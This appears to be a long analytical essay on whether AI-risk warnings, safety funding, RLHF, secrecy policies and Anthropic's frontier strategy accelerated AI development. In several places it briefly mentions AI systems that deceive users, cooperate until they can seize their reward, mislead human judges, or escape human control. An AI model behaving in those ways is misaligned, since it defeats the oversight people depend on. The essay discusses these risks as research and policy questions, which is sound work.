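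The argument assumes that AI could improve suddenly, in what Alexander called a "hard takeoff", perhaps going from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond a human's within a month. It also assumes that a very capable AI would be hard to control. If both assumptions are true, nobody would have time to distribute AI widely enough for people to keep each other in check, and the most careless developer would decide what happens. Alexander agreed that if AI improves slowly and obeys its users, openness could stop one company from gaining too much power, but he thought this benefit was too small to justify the risk of extinction.

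Bill Hibbard defended openness and wanted public pressure against secret, large-scale AI projects. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) expected the first human-level AI to depend on the scale of its computing resources. If he was right, a careless person who downloaded the designs would still lack the machines to run them. His argument looks stronger now than it did then. OpenAI (2024) recalls that by early 2017 its leaders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power.

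But the danger remains if the careless developer is a rich company. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warned that openness about source code and science could make the competition closer when advanced AI arrives, leaving the winner no time for safety measures that cause delay. He had similarly argued in 2011 that a country comfortably ahead in weapons may harm itself by inventing the next bomb early, because its rivals will eventually copy it and any war will be more destructive.

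An acquaintance sent Alexander's essay to Musk in January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant sharing the benefits and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it helped with recruitment for now. Musk answered, "Yup". Musk and Sutskever had thus partly accepted Alexander's objection within weeks of OpenAI's launch, while the company continued to attract researchers with a promise of openness.

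Yudkowsky was far more hostile. He said that OpenAI had come out of a conference on the risk of AI disaster and, in words collected by Quotewise, called it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought the founders feared that an elite would control AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he had written that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". His complaint closely fits the idea of an attention hazard, since the founders had learned that AI would be extremely powerful and concluded that more people should have it.

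### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy, the effective altruists' largest AI funder, also decided to work with OpenAI. In March 2017, its *OpenAI general support* announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. An OpenAI announcement in early 2018 listed him as a director.

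Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on its partnership with OpenAI than on the money. Its staff thought only a few organisations would matter if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI might then have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. They wanted Karnofsky to encourage alignment research, and hoped OpenAI would make such work respectable and give safety researchers somewhere to do it.

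Open Philanthropy initially disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, and it included Scott Alexander's essay among its sources. By 2017 it thought OpenAI had moved closer to its own view, and it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. But Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI when it explained the grant.

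Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, the company must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. Effective altruists who might have criticised OpenAI could now see it as a place to work.

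Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI had launched more than a year before the grant. He thought that without the money it would probably have raised its next funding and created its for-profit company sooner than it did in 2019. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down slightly.

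A critic replied that research depends partly on luck, and compared it to paying $1 million for each draw from an urn in which one ball in a hundred is a breakthrough. If OpenAI had no other money, $30 million would buy a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). If it already had $100 million, the extra $30 million would raise its chance from about 63% to 73%. If it already had $1 billion, the extra money would make almost no difference. Moskovitz pointed out that OpenAI's first donors had promised up to $1 billion, so how much the $30 million mattered depends on whether they would have paid when OpenAI ran short.

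The endorsement could have mattered more than the money, since skilled researchers were scarce. One defender of the grant guessed that people with effective altruist motives had, by working at OpenAI, sped up AI by six months to three years, and admitted that most people's estimates were lower. The grant didn't cause most of them to work there. The defender also thought the influence gained through the board seat was probably worth it. Others argued that even a small improvement in OpenAI's attention to safety could outweigh a tiny increase in speed, but nobody has measured either effect.

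It isn't clear what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns, but that it is generally hard to show what difference a director makes. Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year and was among the safety-minded directors who dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. They didn't have enough support from staff and investors to keep him out, and he returned within days.

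### Would the race have happened anyway?

The main reply to Altman and Nielsen is that AI became profitable. *Deep learning*, which trains networks with many layers of artificial neurons on large amounts of data, began to win major image-recognition contests in 2012. Companies could use it to recognise speech, sort photographs and choose advertisements, whether or not anyone had read Yudkowsky. Thiel's complaint that AI had become mainstream also dates from 2012.

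The competition for researchers also suggests that companies had reasons to race other than the warnings. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year and that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash plus stock. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, dismissed Musk's fears about AI as "hysterical", so he was evidently bidding for researchers for other reasons. Alexander had also heard in 2015 that several teams were already moving faster than anyone expected. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI later built ChatGPT.

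But a company can want better photo software without wanting to build AGI. *Book review* says that in about 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve with scale, and fell behind for a while as a result. OpenAI may therefore have brought large language models forward by years, even though Google had invented the transformer. The warnings almost certainly influenced which companies competed over AI and what the founders said those companies were for. They may also have made the competition start earlier, though it probably would have happened without them.

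Better evidence could narrow this down:

- Records of DeepMind's fundraising in 2010 would show whether other investors were ready to replace Thiel.
- Private messages from before 2015 would show whether Altman and his co-founders wanted to build AGI before they read Bostrom or Yudkowsky.
- Google's internal plans from 2018 to 2022 would show how far it was from building and releasing something like ChatGPT. If it already had a comparable system, OpenAI mainly changed when the public saw one. If it had no plans to build one, OpenAI changed much more.
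- The dates when companies with no ties to the two movements began to pursue AGI would help too. If they started before OpenAI's first successes, they probably didn't need its example.

Even a complete answer wouldn't settle whether the warnings did more harm than good, because they also led people to work on safety.

### Whether talk of a race can create one

Warnings can also speed up AI by convincing developers that their rivals are already racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of describing AI development as one. They argued that racing language can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners, even if nobody has started to race. They proposed describing AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

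Grace's stag hunt shows how this could work. With Grace's payoffs, if player A thinks B will build with probability q, A's expected payoff is −1 − 5q from building and −10q from holding back, so building is better once q is above 20%. If A starts with q at 10%, A holds back. If a speech about the race raises q to 30%, A builds, and B then has a reason to build as well. In a prisoner's dilemma the speech would make no difference, because building would be better for A whatever B did.

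Musk's emails show how a founder can come to believe this. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He also wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months. Overestimating competitors is sensible for a business trying to win customers, but in a stag hunt, two developers who both do it can end up racing even if each would have preferred to wait.

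## Safety research that also speeds up AI

Many people who took the warnings seriously went into alignment research instead of starting companies, but their work can speed up AI too. A technique that makes a model do what its users want also makes it easier to sell, and a company that earns more can afford to train a bigger model.

### Differential development

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended slowing down technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it, which he called *differential technological development*. In biology, this would mean speeding up vaccine research and delaying weapons research. Bostrom thought that people would eventually invent almost everything possible unless science stopped altogether, so changing the order in which technologies arrive was more realistic than permanently preventing any one of them.

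This is harder with AI because a single project can advance both the danger and the protection. Suppose that AGI is 10 years away at the current pace, and that the alignment research needed to control it will take 12 years. AGI will then arrive 24 months too early. A project that saves a year of alignment work and brings AGI forward by a month cuts that shortfall to 13 months. A project that saves the same year but brings AGI forward by 18 months increases the shortfall to 30 months, which leaves everyone worse off than if it had never been done.

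A project does harm if it saves less than one month of alignment work for each month it brings AGI closer. The first project saves 12 months and the second saves two-thirds of a month. A researcher therefore has to estimate both how much alignment work her project saves and how much sooner it brings AGI. If she knows that it saves a year of alignment work, but thinks it could bring AGI forward by anywhere from 6 to 18 months, it might shorten the gap by up to six months or lengthen it by up to six.

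### Training with human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a person would like an answer. They then adjust the first model by trial and error until it gives answers that the reward model scores highly.

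Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step toward harder methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work too complicated to check alone. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and critics complained that alignment researchers had made chatbots sellable. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023).

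He argued that RLHF didn't yet matter much to AI companies' profits. They could do nearly as well with *imitation learning*, which trains a model to copy examples of good answers, and if RLHF became more valuable, somebody would develop it anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought this did little harm, because so few people were working on AI risk in 2018 that losing a week then made little difference. He also thought that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, meaning that progress would jump when somebody did use it.

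One critic in the discussion thought that ChatGPT alone had advanced capability work as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The critic attributed most of this effect to RLHF. The critic also said that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company that had built its own RLHF system, and that many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to talk to and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

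Christiano and the critic disagreed less than this suggests. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would have added 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AGI. If the effect on timelines is proportional, the money would have brought AGI forward by three to ten weeks. RLHF would still have been worth developing if it saved more than ten weeks of alignment work. But the critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far more intense, in which case the harm would be much greater than a few weeks' acceleration.

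It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. It had trained the previous version, text-davinci-002, to copy answers that human reviewers rated highly. Christiano thought the difference between the two models was modest, but other readers pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. Then Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so aggressively that the critic called it "economically unviable". The critic took this as evidence that a chatbot needs RLHF to succeed, but the argument relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft hadn't used it.

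Another reader objected that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if somebody else would have done it later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm, because developing RLHF sooner may also have brought successful chatbots sooner.

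The answer therefore depends on how much alignment researchers gained by having RLHF early. Christiano thought they gained a lot, because many more ambitious proposals also train a model on human judgements, and because RLHF lets researchers study realistic ways a model might mislead the people judging it. Critics said that RLHF hides problems because it trains models to avoid answers that look bad but lets through bad answers that look good. Christiano agreed that some bad answers look fine, but said that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. He and his critics estimated the speed-up in weeks but never estimated how much alignment work RLHF had saved, so nobody can say whether it helped on balance.

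### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. They might one day catch a model planning to deceive its users. They might also discover why a model loses track of long documents, which would help engineers build a better one. The speed-up is harder to estimate than for RLHF, because years could pass before anyone finds a commercial use for a discovery.

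Some alignment researchers have warned that interpretability research could speed up AI, but they don't want all of it to stop. Researchers can do the work without publishing it. Conjecture, an alignment company, adopted a policy to stop dangerous findings from leaking, and made the policy public so that outsiders could hold the company to it. Its staff thought anyone experimenting on large models should be extremely careful about advancing capabilities, though they accepted that secrecy can make researchers less productive.

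A more selective approach is to hold back only those ideas that anyone building AGI would have to discover. The world loses little by not hearing such an idea if it is wrong, and if it is right, somebody else will eventually publish it, after which the researcher can talk freely about any safety work that builds on it. Until then, however, other alignment researchers have to work without the idea. It is also difficult to recognise which ideas are necessary for AGI before anyone has built it.

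### MIRI's private research

MIRI went much further in November 2018, when its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that it would keep most of its results private unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to researchers' worries about openness.

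Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, explained the risk with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, so the square root of 2 might be "between 1.414 and 1.415". This tells users how large the error could be, but it doesn't make the calculation faster. Soares thought that if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. But researchers relied on probability theory to invent the methods that let computers recognise cats, even though the theory isn't enough on its own. Soares thought a good theory of alignment might lead to more powerful AI in the same way, and that nobody could tell in advance whether it would.

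Soares also thought that publishing was making MIRI's researchers worse at their jobs. They knew that a new idea might help capability work, so they avoided ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Soares therefore expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research overall, even though MIRI would get less feedback from outsiders and find it harder to recruit staff and raise money.

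Secrecy also made it harder for donors to decide what to fund. If they funded research they couldn't read, they might be paying people who had discovered nothing, but if they refused, they would be rewarding researchers who published dangerous ideas to get grants.

MIRI nevertheless kept growing for a while. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), it had added three researchers since its 2017 fundraiser and would most likely hire six to eight people by the end of 2019. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and didn't hold a formal winter fundraiser. MIRI continued its research, though it may have lost some donations and recruits because of the policy.

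In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved on to different ideas.

MIRI's secrecy probably did little to slow AI down. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to *gradient descent*, the standard way of training a model by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors. Companies have since made enormous progress with gradient descent. Soares had anticipated this possibility in 2018, when he wrote that MIRI's results were less likely to affect capability work if existing methods were already close to AGI. But MIRI didn't share the technical details, so outsiders can't check whether its results would have sped up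 AI. They also can't learn much from the research's failure, and another researcher could spend years repeating it.

When MIRI later turned from research to campaigning for an international halt, one reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* thought it was too soon to give up on the science. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, the field needed more people with different ideas, and a policy that discouraged outside criticism made it harder to find them.

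### Whether caution stopped useful work

Some people thought the fear that safety research would help capability work had become a bigger problem than the help itself. One of them mocked this fear on LessWrong with the line "I would have solved alignment, but I was worried that would advance timelines" (that is, bring AGI closer).

This critic argued that people who worry about AI keep their research private and stay out of AI companies and prestigious research careers to avoid speeding up AI, even though one person can barely affect its pace. In the critic's view, AGI then arrives at almost the same time, but fewer of the people building it care about the danger. The critic advised worried people to forget about timelines and think only about how to make AI safer. The critic also thought fear distorts their estimates. They readily believe that publishing a capability paper will bring disaster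 closer, but doubt that the prestige it brings could help its author get warnings about AI taken seriously, although both effects are small and uncertain.

The main reply was that timelines are part of safety, since a later AGI leaves more time for research and for governments to act. Someone who ignores timelines might accept a huge speed-up for a tiny improvement in safety. Many people in the two movements think this happened with OpenAI, and that the world would be safer if nobody had founded it. The defender of caution also doubted that all of MIRI's secret work was alignment research, so the institute wasn't necessarily withholding useful solutions.

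Soares's account of researchers shying away from ideas suggests the critic had noticed a real problem. A less drastic solution than forgetting about timelines is for researchers to explore an idea privately and decide later whether it is safe to publish, as MIRI did, without making secrecy the default for everything they discover.

### Measuring and forecasting AI

A good test of a model's abilities gives developers a score to raise, so measuring AI can speed up its development, even though it seems safer than improving AI directly. Christiano wanted researchers to create small, controlled examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a model that cooperates until it gets the chance to seize its reward. A reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that the most realistic examples would need the same abilities that make future systems dangerous, so building them would advance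 capabilities.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote a contested account of her time there, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She recalled that people discouraged her from publishing even an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, because they feared that open discussion of the subject among rationalists would make it come sooner. She also wrote that researchers were told not to ask what their colleagues were working on.

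A dispute arose in 2025 after three forecasters left Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a company that provides training data to help AI replace human workers. Epoch AI had received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy, so effective altruist donors had helped pay for the early work of people who now wanted to speed AI up.

Chris Leong, who writes on the EA Forum, called this "a massive burning of the commons". He thought forecasting organisations should employ people with a range of views, because a group that agrees about everything will miss its own mistakes. But he also thought people would share information with these organisations only if they trusted the staff not to use it to make money by speeding up AI. He thought donors would now have less reason to fund Epoch, however good its research was, and that employers should consider what a person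 might do with the skills and reputation gained from a job.

Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, replied that speeding up AI was probably good because it would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, and he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. Leong answered that AI was already moving incredibly fast. He accepted that speeding it up might make sense if AGI were very far away, because dangerous biotechnology could otherwise cause a catastrophe first. That reasoning is based on differential development, the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters, but Barnett's argument doesn't depend on that order. By his reasoning, a project that adds no safety could still be worthwhile because it brings AI's benefits sooner.

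Other readers defended Epoch's hiring. One said that an organisation couldn't employ people who disagreed about AI and also guarantee that none of them would later act on their views. If it hired only people who expected AGI soon and thought it very dangerous, its forecasts would repeat what they already believed. That would have excluded one of Mechanize's founders, who thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away. Leong said he wasn't asking for everyone to expect AGI soon, and another reader added that people who expect AGI to take decades may still not want to hurry it. Hiring such people would bring some variety, but a forecaster who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to avoid speeding AI up, so Epoch would have to accept either less disagreement among its staff or less trust.

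Another complaint was that an optimist about AI can earn a fortune from a start-up, and may then find it harder to admit being wrong. Nobody showed that this had happened at Mechanize, and Leong said he had no way of knowing. But even honest people face this incentive, and it affects optimists more than pessimists.

### Getting AI to do alignment research

Leong's criticism grew sharper when Mechanize turned to automating software engineering. Many alignment researchers also hope for AI systems that can write code and run experiments, because these could help with their own work. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team was already planning to build such assistants. But the same systems could also help capability researchers, who do many of the same tasks.

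In the earlier example, AGI was 10 years away and alignment research needed 12. If AI assistants made both capability work and alignment research five times as fast, AGI would arrive in 2 years and alignment research would finish in 2.4. The shortfall would drop from 2 years to about 5 months, but AGI would still come first, and governments would have 8 fewer years to prepare. If capability work became five times as fast, alignment research would have to become more than six times as fast to finish first.

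A company could try to achieve this by giving its alignment researchers more of the assistants' time. But capability researchers can often see from a test score whether an idea has worked, while nobody has an equally clear test of whether a superintelligent system is safe. Judging a safety idea is even harder if it came from an AI system that people don't yet trust. One of Christiano's readers similarly objected that a machine for generating and checking ideas would also be useful to reckless people, and that more advanced AI deserves less trust.

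Christiano expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work once they had systems much closer to being dangerous, which makes help from AI more valuable at that stage. Barnett doubted that there would be a *software singularity*, in which AI improves its own software at an ever faster rate. He thought automating software engineering would bring large gains mainly because software engineers do a large and growing share of office work. If he is right, capability work will speed up less than many people fear, but alignment researchers who were counting on AI to make up for lost time will probably also get less help.

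## The argument for building AI at the frontier

Barnett defended speeding AI up by pointing to its benefits. Anthropic's founders had another reason for building it: they thought a careful company near the front of the field could make everyone's AI safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he expected the industry as a whole to be less dangerous with Anthropic in it than without it. The full argument has six premises:

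1. Other people will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company joins them.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it.
3. Safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models.
4. A leading company can influence how its rivals behave and what laws governments pass.
5. A company that is ahead can spend some of its lead on safety.
6. These gains are larger than the harm of adding a competitor.

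Research, influence and a lead that leaves time for caution are separate benefits, so someone who doubts one of them can still support building at the frontier if the others are large enough. But the argument fails if nobody else would build powerful AI, if a careful builder is no safer than a careless one, or if the extra competition does more harm than good.

### Whether others would build it anyway

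*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where a single explosion could kill them all. Anyone who slows down too much to avoid the mines may let someone less careful get ahead. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, hoped that careful developers would together stay powerful enough to stop careless ones from releasing dangerous systems. They probably couldn't do that if they gave up building AI.

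Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Amodei, in an earlier essay, said flatly that others would go ahead regardless and ruled out doing much about it.

The premise that others will build advanced AI anyway must also specify when. If they would have taken ten years longer on their own, a new company that speeds them up takes away ten years the world could have used to prepare. By 2021 several companies could build large models, but Anthropic's founders had helped make that possible. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the founders worked out in 2019 that AI improves predictably with more computing power and data. The same team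 then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's first famous language model.

Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, cited in The Week's press round-up *Anthropic* (2026), rejects industry leaders' claim that nobody can stop AI. He accuses them of holding everyone "hostage" by warning that a slowdown would wreck the American economy, and insists that people are still free to refuse. That is true, but a founder still has to decide what to do if people don't refuse.

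Nate Soares of MIRI raised a more practical objection in his 2026 post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He was unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life if you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he thought anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to limit unchecked progress, and the United States to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. These proposals make it harder to treat the race as inevitable, because a company that can change its rivals' habits and its country's laws can presumably also affect how fast everyone is going. Anthropic's defenders can claim both that the race is inevitable and that Anthropic can influence it only if its influence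 is strong enough to make rivals more careful but too weak to stop them. That is possible, since a rival gives up much less by adopting a new safety test than by delaying for a year, but the defenders have to argue for it.

### Whether a careful builder is safer

Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on developers' choices, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether a terrorist can use a model to design a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make these risks very small.

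Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. He agrees that incompetent developers can make AI much more dangerous, and that safeguards deal with most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, any company that builds one will lose control of it, however well run the company is.

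In 2023, Anthropic described three possibilities for how hard AI safety might be. If safety is easy, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If it is hard but achievable, Anthropic could find and spread ways to train powerful systems safely. If it is impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn others. Anthropic also cautioned that a world where safety is impossible might look like one where it is easy until somebody had built a very powerful system. The warning could therefore come too late, after Anthropic had spent years helping to bring that system closer.

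The LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* describes a discussion of this disagreement between its author and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee. They agreed that a lot depends on whether there is a 15% chance that making superintelligence safe would require a pause of ten years or more. Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5%. The author said that at 5% they would be unsure how to weigh this danger against catastrophic misuse of AI.

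Suppose that a careful frontier company does some good if the world doesn't need a long pause, and some harm if the world does need one, because the company makes a pause less likely. If the chance of needing a long pause is 5%, the company is worth having unless the harm would be more than 19 times as large as the good (0.95/0.05). At 15%, the limit falls to about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15). If only a long pause would prevent extinction, the harm could easily exceed either limit.

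### Whether safety research needs the frontier

Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need large models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles, which a weak model can't do well.
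- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, because they want to protect people from future models.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

These are good reasons for researchers to have access to frontier models, but they don't show that another company has to build them. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and says Anthropic has begun to do so. If OpenAI and Google did the same, outsiders could study their models without adding a competitor. But the companies could withdraw that access, and an evaluator who finds a better way to train a model can't make them use it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that an organisation also needs practice at quickly putting safety research into real systems.

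Critics have also asked why Anthropic couldn't stay slightly behind the leaders. It once did something close to this with the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, used for safety research, and released only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic got much of the research benefit without showing rivals what was possible or giving them a new product to beat. This would be harder now because training a frontier model costs so much that a company needs customers to pay for the next one.

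Amodei's later comments make the early research look less valuable. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too weak. But in 2023 Anthropic said it urgently needed the models of the time for safety research. Both can be true if Anthropic mainly needed to build up its staff and methods before the important models arrived. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", which is a better argument for being at the frontier in 2026 than for having raced there in 2023.

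### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's influence over its rivals a *race to the top*. He means making safety a competitive advantage so that other companies copy it for selfish reasons. The term doesn't refer to rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe one.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because they have heard about some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

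This should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that a company would rather adopt than lose a good engineer, such as publishing a report on a model's risks. It should work badly when restraint means losing a lot of business. If Anthropic holds back a finished model for four months, a rival that doesn't do the same can win customers who won't wait. Amodei doesn't say what X was or which companies adopted it, so nobody can check the story. Mowshowitz calls it a "cool dynamic" but worries that candidates may praise X just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much recruits care about it.

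The clearest documented case of copying is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules linking a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later review of what its own policy had achieved. According to that review, the policy led OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then put the idea of such a framework into law. Mowshowitz accepts this part of Anthropic's account, even though he is angry about the rest of the policy's history.

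The copying achieved less than Anthropic had hoped. Companies still didn't agree on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments moved slowly. Other companies can also copy a leader's bad decisions. After Anthropic dropped its promise not to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else had already done so, Mowshowitz reported that some outsiders wondered why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

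Outside evaluators may become a second case. Amodei points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to those Anthropic had already committed to. The accord came only weeks after his essay, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic's example influenced it.

If commercial success gives Anthropic influence over the law, that influence could also help or harm safety, depending on which legislation the company wants. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes a dispute between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for SB 53 and export controls. Calvin cited, among other things, a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

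Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic's rivals copy its ambition as well as its safety practices. He thinks Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to win the race to the top, and is drawing other companies into both races. An engineer may choose Anthropic because of its safety reports, but she may also choose it because it has the best model. If she tells Google she chose it for the model, Google has a reason to build a better one.

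Amodei accepts part of this. He says a company can pull its rivals upward more strongly if it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason not to fight for first place. According to Calvin's list, though, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". If that is true, Anthropic can't ease the pressure on the field by dropping back slightly, and if it isn't, the case for leading is much weaker.

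### Spending a lead on safety

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It could finish a model, spend five months testing it and fixing problems, and still release it first. To do this, the company has to have a lead, keep rivals from stealing it, and be willing to give it up.

Amodei says Anthropic has already done this. He wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The following month he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability work. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026), Anthropic says it moved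 more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and security.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, questions how anyone outside Anthropic could verify the six-week delay, since outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the day training starts. The blogger still thinks Anthropic delayed something, because it had described a delay of more than a month in a document for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the company kept releasing new products during the autumn, so customers may not have noticed any slowdown.

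The day before Amodei's announcement, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic would have hardly any lead when it needed one most. CA23 tried to infer the company's plan from its behaviour. In CA23's view, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It then plans to pause and use up its lead on alignment research, let AI rapidly improve itself, and gamble on a *pivotal act*, a decisive step that stops anyone else from causing a catastrophe.

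CA23 started with the case for Anthropic's plan. Making humanity permanently safe is very hard, and few people have laid out a complete way to do it. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the plan might even be the best available. Anthropic's models obviously misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and the company has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices. CA23 also suggested that people today aren't very moral, which might give Anthropic a reason to gather power.

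CA23 nevertheless called the strategy "deeply flawed". It first argued that, as things stood, Anthropic would probably have less than a month's lead by the time it reached the most capable AI it could control. This is consistent with what Amodei wrote about Mythos, because he was describing early 2026 and CA23 was predicting the future. But it means that a lead of several months can disappear, perhaps because the company has already used it up.

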